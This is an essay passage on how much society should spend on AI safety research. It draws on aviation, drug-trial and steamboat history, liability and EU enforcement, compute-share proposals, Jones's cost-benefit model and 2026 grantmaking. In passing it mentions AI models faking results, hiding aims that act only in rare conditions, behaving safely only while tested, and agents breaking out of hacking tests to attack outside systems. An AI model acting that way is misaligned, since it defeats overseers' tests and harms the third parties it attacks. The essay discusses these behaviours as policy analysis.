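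The National Research Council's *Advancing Aeronautical Safety* (2010) describes how NASA, the FAA and companies divided aviation safety research. NASA did long-term research on basic questions, such as how cracks start and grow. The FAA studied urgent problems and whatever it needed to know for its rules, and companies did the research needed for their own products. There is no reliable total for the companies' spending, because safety is part of nearly everything an aircraft manufacturer does.

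Public and private money could also support the same device. In January 1997 the Defense Department released a version of its digital map of the world's terrain, which manufacturers could use in equipment that warned pilots of high ground ahead. Some airlines were already installing such equipment voluntarily. Many were willing to buy a device that used the map, although none would have mapped the whole world for this purpose.

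Estimates of the improvement depend on what people count. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007) reported a 65% fall in the rate of fatal accidents, while the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported a 73% fall in the risk of a fatal accident. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives an 83% fall in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits a joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, along with new aircraft, regulations and other work. Nobody has separated out NASA's contribution, so the number of lives its $500 million saved can't be calculated.

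### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for nearly all the trials of their own new drugs because they need the results to get FDA approval and cannot sell the drugs without it.

*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimates that companies spend about $1.4 billion on research and development for each drug that reaches the market, including spending on drugs that fail. They spend about $965 million of this, or 69%, during the period of human trials. Counting what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited raises the total to about $2.6 billion. It also lowers the trials' share to 57%, because companies spend the laboratory money years earlier and so forgo more returns on it. The figures are based on confidential data from ten companies, and other researchers have reached much lower totals. The trials' share is therefore approximate, but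 it is clearly a large part of the cost.

Companies accept this cost because a patent stops competitors from selling the same drug for some years. They seldom pay to test a new use for an old drug that anyone can make. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the British government funded the trial that showed dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

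### Why companies pay for some safety and not for the rest

A company pays for safety if customers will buy it or if somebody will punish the company for lacking it. In January 1997, Boeing agreed to modify the rudders of hundreds of its 737s before the government had finished writing a rule requiring it. Boeing's name was on the aircraft, so another crash would have hurt its sales.

Companies are less willing to pay for knowledge that competitors can copy. Suppose ten steamboat companies would each save $300 if they knew why boilers exploded, and a study to find out would cost $1,500. Together they would save $3,000, so the study is worth doing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $1,200 while the other nine got the results free, so each would do better to wait for another to pay.

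Companies also spend too little on preventing harm to other people. If a boiler explosion costs the owner $10,000 and the passengers $90,000, an owner who thinks only of profit will ignore nine tenths of the damage when deciding whether to buy a better boiler. Passengers could refuse to travel on dangerous boats, but most could not tell a good boiler from a bad one.

These two problems need different remedies. Rules and lawsuits can make owners pay for harm to passengers, but they will not necessarily persuade anyone to study boilers for the whole industry's benefit. Public money can fund that research, but owners may still ignore the results. Steamboat safety required both remedies. The inspectors of 1852 could require a pressure test only because people knew of one that worked.

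The history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shows a risk of relying on public money. The AEC had the funds and knew what it needed to find out, but it also wanted the nuclear industry to grow and did not welcome results that might slow that growth. A government that hopes to win a race to build advanced AI could behave the same way, and so could a company that lets its product developers set the budget for safety research.

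AI companies have good commercial reasons to fund some alignment research. A customer soon notices when a programming model ignores instructions or fakes a result, and can switch to another model. Public comparisons such as Gray Swan's cheating rates make this easier. But customers cannot tell whether a model has a hidden aim it would act on only in rare conditions. If a company published a reliable way to detect such aims, competitors could use it immediately. Keeping the method secret might attract customers, but it would leave other companies' models as dangerous as before. A drug patent lets a company publish its results and still profit from them, but most alignment research has no such protection.

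If this argument is right, companies will spend some money on alignment, but too little. OpenAI published its experiments with Apollo Research on covert actions, even though competitors could learn from them. Many people at AI companies care about the danger for its own sake, and they would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else. There are also only a few leading developers, so each gains a larger share of the benefit from shared knowledge than a steamboat owner did. They could also split the cost more easily, if competition authorities allowed it and the companies trusted one another.

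### Whether regulation ends safety races

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have often raced to cut corners on safety, and that regulators know how to end such races. Their examples include steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies in these industries raced because other people bore the cost of accidents, and they no longer gained by being careless once rules made them bear that cost themselves.

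Many steamboat owners supported the licensing of engineers in 1852. Langlois and his colleagues suggest they may have done so because it removed a competitive disadvantage. An owner who chose to hire only qualified engineers had higher costs than one who hired anybody, but licensing required all owners to hire qualified engineers. AI companies that want to test their models for longer are in a similar position, and a rule that applied to all of them could help.

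Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern evidence is a comparison of Waymo with three less cautious developers of self-driving cars: Cruise, Uber and Tesla. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety. One of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold the unit two years later. Tesla was also aggressive, and critics accused it of using its customers as test drivers. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations, but they could not yet say how much its approach would cost.

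Cruise supports the argument best, because a regulator took away something the company could not do without. Uber's business was also losing a lot of money for other reasons, and Tesla had not suffered decisive consequences. In all four cases, people could see a crash and identify the car and its manufacturer. Regulators had licensed drivers and vehicles for a century and already knew what an unacceptable accident looked like. An AI regulator would have to decide what counts as unsafe behaviour before it could withdraw permission.

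Safety rules can also take a long time to arrive. The first fatal steamboat explosion in the United States was in 1816. Congress passed a law in 1838, only after a particularly terrible accident, and took another 14 years to correct its faults and make it effective. Steamboats still worked in much the same way in 1852, so the new law was not out of date. If an AI law took 14 years to correct, it would apply to systems very different from those it was written for.

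The steamboat inspectors also had a cheap test that predicted whether a boiler was safe. Nobody has an equivalent for alignment, since a dangerous model may detect that it is being tested and behave safely during the test. Some of the research has to come before the rules, so the prospect of regulation is not a reason to delay funding it.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Lawsuits can encourage safety because a company that must compensate everyone it harms has reason to look for dangers, including ones the government has never thought of. The 1838 law tried to use this incentive by having courts presume that the owner of an exploded boiler had been negligent unless the owner could show otherwise. But passengers brought few suits, partly because many owners were too poor to pay damages.

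Even a very rich company is too poor to pay for a large enough catastrophe. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and releasing its new model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. American policymakers generally value the prevention of one death at about $10 million, so the damage would come to $10 trillion. The expected harm is

1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is

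1/1,000 × $500 billion = $500 million.

A $2 billion precaution that removed the risk would gain society $8 billion on average, but the company would lose $1.5 billion by paying for it. A court award of the full $10 trillion would not change this, because the company could not pay it, and if the accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

Insurance can help with moderate losses, since an insurer may charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, but it did not solve the problem for nuclear power. In 1957 American insurers would cover each reactor for only $60 million, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million of government coverage and capped total claims at $560 million. The Act led companies to build reactors, but it also freed them from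 paying for most of the damage from a severe accident. Protection against such accidents had to come largely from the Atomic Energy Commission's rules and research.

Alignment failures are also difficult for courts because someone has to show which company caused the harm. The victims of Anthropic's hacking tests did not know about the attacks until Anthropic told them. A company that expects to be sued over the failures it finds also has a reason not to look hard for them. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits, and an AI liability law might need similar protection for companies that report their own failures.

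### Europe's enforcement powers

A regulator can punish a company for taking a risk even if no harm has resulted. The European Commission has had this power under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

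These fines would be far too small to compensate for a catastrophe, but they could still deter violations. A company that cares only about profit will obey a rule if obeying costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If the Commission would detect one violation in five, the expected fine is €300 million, so the company would take a precaution costing €200 million but might skip one costing €400 million. Better detection would therefore strengthen the law without higher fines. The power to restrict sales could be a stronger threat, since losing European customers might cost a company much more than 3% of its turnover.

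The Commission may soon make its first important use of these powers. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after agents from both companies had broken out of hacking tests.

The cases will test how far the law reaches. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for selling a dangerous model but might have no power over the experiments in which that model first broke out.

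## How much to spend on reducing AI risk

If AI companies pay for too little alignment research, somebody has to decide how much more society needs. One approach is to reserve a fixed share of AI spending for safety. Another is cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the cost of the harm it would prevent. A fixed share is easier to announce, and people can agree on one without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But a share chosen without regard to the danger could be far too small or too large.

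### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, which *Science* published in May 2024, described this as comparable to the funding for making AI more capable. It argued that the dangers were large, that few people had worked on many of the problems, and that by one estimate only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. It did not derive the one-third figure from an estimate of the risk.

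Earlier industries offer no standard share of spending to copy. Drug companies spend more than half of the cost of developing a medicine on human trials, but that share results from the cost of the trials regulators require rather than from a target anyone set.

The proposal also defines safety broadly, to include studying models' internals, testing for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and defending against cyberattacks and biological threats. A company could spend a third of its budget on this work but very little on finding out whether its models have hidden aims.

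### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

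The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute has been roughly tripling every year. If its computing power grew that fast, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while safety's share of the total fell from a fifth to less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two.

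### A share of what?

Estimates of how much companies devote to safety depend on what people measure. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched public profiles and websites for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the count too low, but none gave its own figure. xAI did not respond.

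Anthropic's safety share looks larger when measured by computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in one week of July 2026, and research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

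The 6% leaves out the computing power that serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's financial filings that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, free users and internal use. Safety's 6% of research computing would be about 4.4% of all computing power if research took 73% of the total, and 3% if research took half.

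According to Josh You, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. A third of that annual total would be about $13 billion, but if research took half of the total, a third of the research portion would be about $7 billion. A campaigner and a company could therefore both agree to "a third" and mean very different amounts.

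The percentage is different again when safety spending is measured against capital spending, because capital spending includes data centres that mainly serve customers. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on safety. That could be 10% of its $15 billion research budget, 5% of its $30 billion compute bill and 2.5% of its $60 billion in capital spending.

Counting publications is easier but less reliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort 378 blog posts and papers by their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams had started to publish more. The count also gives a short post the same weight as a major study.

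### What counts as safety research

A method that makes a model follow instructions better makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic counted work that was an even mix of safety and capability research as capability research, but a company legally required to spend a minimum amount on safety would have good reason to count it as safety research, since relabelling old projects costs less than starting new ones.

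The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid arguing over which research counts as safety research. The government would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. The minimum would start at about 5% and could rise to 25%. At 25%, another 70% would serve outside customers, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company could still use the safety share for capability research, but it would bear the whole cost and give the results to its competitors.

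This would remove much of the incentive to cheat, but it could make the research less useful. Companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and researchers would then learn less about the most advanced models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing, with details of each job, so that auditors can check how the companies classify it.

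Gan's model suggests the definition matters more than the exact percentage. In the model, a company starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers. Safety researchers learn some things without dedicated compute, and additional compute has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share to 10% therefore speeds up their learning by only about a fifth.

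Gan then supposes that a regulator must fix the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. If safety work does not also advance capability, not knowing this adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with the best fixed shares chosen with full knowledge. If safety work does advance capability, the increase is about 5 or 6 points in the main cases. These numbers come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but they support fixed shares as a workable rule, provided that auditors can tell when safety research is also speeding up AI.

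Extra compute for safety also has to be taken from some other use. Using Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan finds that customers would lose less, for the same reduction in risk, if it came from capability research than if it came from the compute that serves them.

The AI Futures Project considers such limits imperfect substitutes for limiting the risk itself. A budget based on risk requires an estimate of how much harm the money would prevent.

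### Jones's model

Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right response to Covid, but many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

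The usual value of a statistical life gives a better starting point. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that amount is roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the entire risk, and how much they should spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

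In the model, people divide their income *y* between consumption and an amount *x* for mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk. After *T* years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*). If it doesn't, people enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value *V*. They choose *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u* is the satisfaction people get from consumption, and *β* gives the future slightly less weight. They should keep increasing *x* until another dollar of mitigation would do them no more good than another dollar of consumption.

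Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending in this way:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀ + *φ* × *δ*₀ × e^(−*αx*)

The risk without any spending is *δ*₀, and *φ* is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove. *α* sets how quickly spending removes this portion. Jones chooses *α* by asking what fraction of the removable risk would be eliminated by spending a year's GDP, and calls that fraction *ξ*.

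In the baseline, the risk is 1% and the danger comes after 10 years. Half of the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

When spending is small, the best share of income to spend is approximately

*s* ≈ *W* − 1 / (*ξ* × *T*).

*W* is people's willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income. Ten million dollars is about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. By the time the danger arrives, a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left to live instead of 40. With that and the discount for the future, the figure falls to about 120. *W* is then 120 × 1% × ½, or 0.60. The other term is 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 0.20, so the formula gives

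0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40,

or 40% of GDP.

Jones points out that this is too large for the approximation to hold. The exact answer satisfies

e^(*αs*) = *α* × *W* × (1 − *s*)²,

where *α* is −10 × ln(1 − 0.5), or about 6.93. At a share of 15.8%, both sides are about 3. The approximation goes wrong because it ignores most of the diminishing returns to mitigation, and correcting for those alone brings 40% down to about 21%. It also ignores the fact that people value each remaining dollar more as they give up consumption, which accounts for the rest of the fall.

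With half the risk, the approximation gives 10% and the exact solution is 8.3%. Jones's other results show how much the answer depends on what money can achieve:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
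| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

Spending is below the baseline in both of the last two rows. People should spend less if mitigation works badly, because the money does little to reduce the risk, and also if it works very well, because they need less of it.

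Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. By Jones's approximation, people should spend nothing when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.60, or 3. The left side would fall to 0.6 if mitigation were five times less effective, and to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%. In either case, the first dollar would do more good if spent on consumption than on mitigation.

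### An error in the units

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for 10 years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

The formula contains a units error. Willingness to pay is a single sum, equal to 60% of one year's income, but the formula treats it as an amount people could pay in each of the 10 years. Spread over the decade, it is 6% of income a year. Since 0.06 − 0.20 is less than zero, the best amount to spend at the baseline values is nothing. Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 repeat the error.

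Correcting the exact equation has the same effect as dividing the risk by 10, so each share in the table is right for a risk 10 times as high. The correct share is 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model can still justify very large budgets at those estimates, but not at a risk of 1%.

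Jones concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no value. With the corrected arithmetic, spending that much is justified only if the risk is higher, or mitigation more effective, than in the baseline. The average of 8.1% would also fall sharply, because none of the simulations behind it had a risk above 2%.

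### Where the engineering comparison enters

Nobody knows what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, and no government will spend that much. In the slides, Jones also suggests a smaller budget of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, and calls it straightforward to justify. That is roughly $290 per American per year, or $2,900 over a decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, a decade of this spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points.

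On Jones's baseline curve, the money would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. But the curve is not very informative about the first $100 billion, because Jones set it by guessing the effect of a sum 300 times larger. If funders choose the best projects first, the early money could reduce the risk much more than the curve implies.

The comparison with earlier engineering affects estimates of how large the risk would be without the extra money and how much of that risk research could remove. If LeCun is right that developers will make AI safe by ordinary refinement, the risk without a public programme is small, and some public money would only replace what companies would have spent anyway. If Yudkowsky is right, the risk is very large, but research may not remove much of it before the first critical try, and a halt in development might do more good. Bengio and colleagues also say they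 don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

The case for funding research is strongest between these views, where the danger is serious, companies will not deal with it on their own, and research can substantially reduce it. Barak holds such a position, since he sees alignment as an engineering problem but expects markets and institutions to adapt too slowly.

The two extremes are not equally strong reasons to withhold money, however. The table shows how much of the risk a programme of $100 billion a year for 10 years would have to remove to be worth its cost to Americans:

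| Risk without the programme | Fraction of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.06% |

An optimist who puts the risk at 0.1% can reasonably doubt that a trillion dollars of public money would remove nearly a third of it. To oppose the spending, a pessimist who puts the risk at 50% would have to believe that the money could not reduce it by even one part in 1,700. That is a very strong claim about research, unless the pessimist thinks the money would do harm by speeding up dangerous AI.

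### Counting other people

In Jones's selfish baseline, people care only about their own lives. If they also value one future generation as large as the present one, the published estimate of the best amount to spend rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the units corrected, including that generation matters even more, because it raises the best amount from nothing to a few percent of GDP a year.

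A later extension of the model estimates people's altruism from government spending on foreign aid. The consumption that countries give up to save strangers' lives shows roughly how much they value those lives. Reducing the risk from AI would protect about 8 billion people, most of them strangers to whoever pays.

The extension starts from a rougher calculation of Jones's. It assumes that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its size, and multiplies this effectiveness by the risk and the value of life:

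0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

Adding the altruism implied by foreign aid raises this to about 4%. Both figures are totals expressed as a share of one year's GDP. Spread over 10 years, they come to about 0.18% and 0.4% of GDP a year, or roughly $56 billion and $124 billion in the United States. These budgets are still large, and justifying them requires no more concern for strangers than governments already show.

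Shulman and Thornley make a broader argument of this kind about nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on reducing these risks than governments do now. They also think democratic governments cannot base policy on longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future and so can justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation to prevent extinction.

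### Objections to the cost-benefit case

Critics can fairly say that the probabilities have no sound basis, because they come from opinions, not records of past catastrophes. Running ten million simulations doesn't solve this, since Jones chose the ranges the computer drew from. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's reply that even a 1% risk of disaster would justify "economically large and meaningful" action. The error in the units weakens this reply, because going from 1% to 5% can raise the model's recommended spending from nothing to 8.3% of GDP.

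A better reply is that a government that declines to estimate the risk must still choose a budget, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were tiny or research were useless. It can instead ask what it would have to believe for a given budget to be worthwhile, as in the table above. Many people who could not name a probability could still say whether removing 0.6% of a 5% risk seems achievable. By this test, a budget of tens of billions is much easier to defend than one of several trillion.

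Another objection is that the best health charities can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's model. But the $10 million is what Americans will give up to avoid one expected death among themselves, not the cost of preventing one. Jones asks whether a country should consume less and protect itself more, and the existence of a cheap way to save people elsewhere does not settle that question.

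The objection is much stronger for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. A trillion dollars would have to cut it by 2.5 points, over 80 times the reduction that would justify Americans spending the same sum to protect themselves. Health charities could not spend a trillion dollars and still save a life for every $5,000, but they are a realistic alternative for a donor with a few million. Such a donor should fund AI safety only if a particular project looks unusually effective or if future generations are given a lot of weight.

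Finally, mitigation in the model covers much more than alignment research, so none of the model's percentages is a budget for that research. The risk Jones models includes people using AI to design a deadly virus, and the possible remedies listed in the slides include slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research. If a slowdown cost the economy 1% of GDP, that would count as mitigation spending even if no researcher received a grant. Similarly, most of the cost of Covid-19 was lost business.

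This objection is correct. The usual reply is that the present research effort is so small that it could grow many times over and still be a minor part of the total, which is true but does not show that more money would be well spent. In the model, extra spending always lowers the risk, but some safety researchers believe that others in their field have made the danger worse, and a sudden $100 billion a year could pay for a great deal of bad work. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could raise the money, but finding projects worth funding would be harder.

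## What to fund, and when

Charities, governments and AI companies all pay for research on making AI safe, but few of them publish complete figures.

### Spending in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

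These are promises, and some of them cover several years. For example, its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research to spend over two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. The same money can also appear in more than one total. FAR.AI, a safety research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, including some from Coefficient Giving, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Other foundations plan to give hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, but those figures are rough.

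Government spending is harder to add up, because much of it goes to institutes that also do other work. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that had £27 million (about $36 million) by early 2026. Not all of this is public money. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers.

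AI companies do not publish safety budgets, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. The company spends roughly $40 billion a year on computing. If safety work took the same share of that as it did in July, 3% to 4.4%, it would cost between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion a year. One company may therefore spend more on safety than the largest charity does, though the company also decides what counts as safety.

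All these sums are small compared with the cost of building AI. Coefficient Giving's billion dollars would pay for about nine days of Anthropic's computing. It is 1% of the $100 billion a year that Charles Jones considers easy to justify.

### What believers in iteration would fund

A funder who expects AI failures to appear early and be survivable will fund evaluations, monitoring, and investigations of what goes wrong in use, so that failures can be found and repaired. The grants to Epoch and Redwood partly fit this approach. Epoch measures what AI can do and plans to roughly triple its capacity. Redwood works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is misaligned.

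Companies will pay for much of this work, so a charity or government that trusts iteration should fund the parts that companies would do badly. Independent investigation, such as METR and Redwood's study of the Hugging Face attack, is a good candidate, though funding alone would not give investigators the right to demand evidence.

### Resolution and the case for theory

People who expect no second attempt at aligning AI want research whose results would still hold for AI much stronger than any they can safely test. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant for this kind of work. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at UK AISI, leads it with colleagues from AISI and from Timaeus, a research group that uses pure mathematics to study how neural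 networks learn.

AI companies can check that a model behaves well in training and in tests. Resolution calls for reasons to believe that the model will also behave well in situations nobody can control, such as long tasks in the real world. It describes the companies' methods as mostly reactive, and says such methods work but give no indication of when they will fail.

One method under study is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. Mathematicians might prove that the honest debater wins whenever both argue as well as possible. But training might never produce debaters that good, and the proof would then be useless in practice. A theory of how neural networks learn could show how trained debaters actually argue. Resolution put researchers on both problems in one organisation because a partial answer to one may fill a gap in the other.

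For some simple learning algorithms, mathematicians can already prove that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data, but nobody has such a proof for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove similar results under simplifying assumptions, and then to change real training to fit those assumptions more closely. It does not expect to prove that a superintelligence is safe. It says it knows of no single approach that is very likely to succeed, so it is pursuing several.

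Research that fails could also be useful. In an interview summarised by Reed, Irving pointed out that finding a fundamental obstacle to an alignment method could justify slowing down. Resolution gives this as a reason for staying outside the AI companies, where it would be easier to raise the alarm. It also thinks safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few ideas.

Coefficient Giving's general reasons for making bigger grants now are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a lot of new charitable money may follow. It also considers money received today worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing as the likely sources of the new money.

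The process took six weeks from the first conversation, which is very fast for a sum this large and a field where good work is hard to recognise. The terms reduce the risk somewhat, because Resolution gets $108 million as a base and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project spreads far less money over many more ideas. It received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. One grant goes to economists at Yale and MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could keep an AI in check, including by controlling what it remembers. Another goes to Stanford researchers with a training method whose results should be easier to predict than those of today's methods.

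The numbers are also evidence about whether money or good proposals are in shorter supply. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the same average would have cost about £18 million, or $25 million. Those applicants faced a real shortage of money, but Coefficient Giving committed 14 times that amount in one month of 2026. It now says staff time is the main limit on its growth, and there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

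OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a tiny sum for the company but about a fifth of the fund. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* defends iterative deployment and says that OpenAI's own researchers are best placed for work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. But it also allows that today's main methods may not scale as the company expects, in which case the world would need outsiders who had been working on "uncorrelated" ideas. This reasoning is sound, and Dung and Mai reached the same conclusion about safety techniques that share the same weaknesses.

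### Speculative risk and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would instead fund resilience first, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk that may turn out to be zero. Securing a hospital's computers also protects it from ordinary criminals, so the money is well spent even if misalignment never becomes dangerous.

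In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suggest, for example, that governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, offer rewards for reporting software flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. One precedent is "fuzzers", programs that have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, but defenders used them to repair their own systems first.

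Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience is hard to achieve. Congress has to approve the money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations have to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Some of their proposals could also backfire. For example, they favour releasing models openly to encourage competition, but accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. And resilience protects people only against harms they can recover from.

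Charities already fund some of it. Coefficient Giving's spending on biosecurity rose from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on how people use AI in practice. They say very little is known about how criminals use it, and that databases of AI incidents depend on what journalists happen to report. They add that "research funding is an area in which compromise is healthy", since paying for one kind of study does not prevent paying for another.

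The AI Futures Project rejects both the category of speculative risk and the compromise. It points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not call speculative. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group compares the argument to one that some commentators made in early March 2020, that a global Covid-19 pandemic was too uncertain to worry about. It thinks those commentators treated great uncertainty as evidence of safety.

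The AI Futures Project says that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences. A compromise that moved more money towards "normal" concerns would therefore favour the side that already has most of it. This is a fair answer to the claim that safety research neglects ordinary harms, but the figure covers papers rather than dollars and predates the large grants of 2026. It also leaves part of the complaint unanswered, because papers on biased hiring software would not show how criminals use AI.

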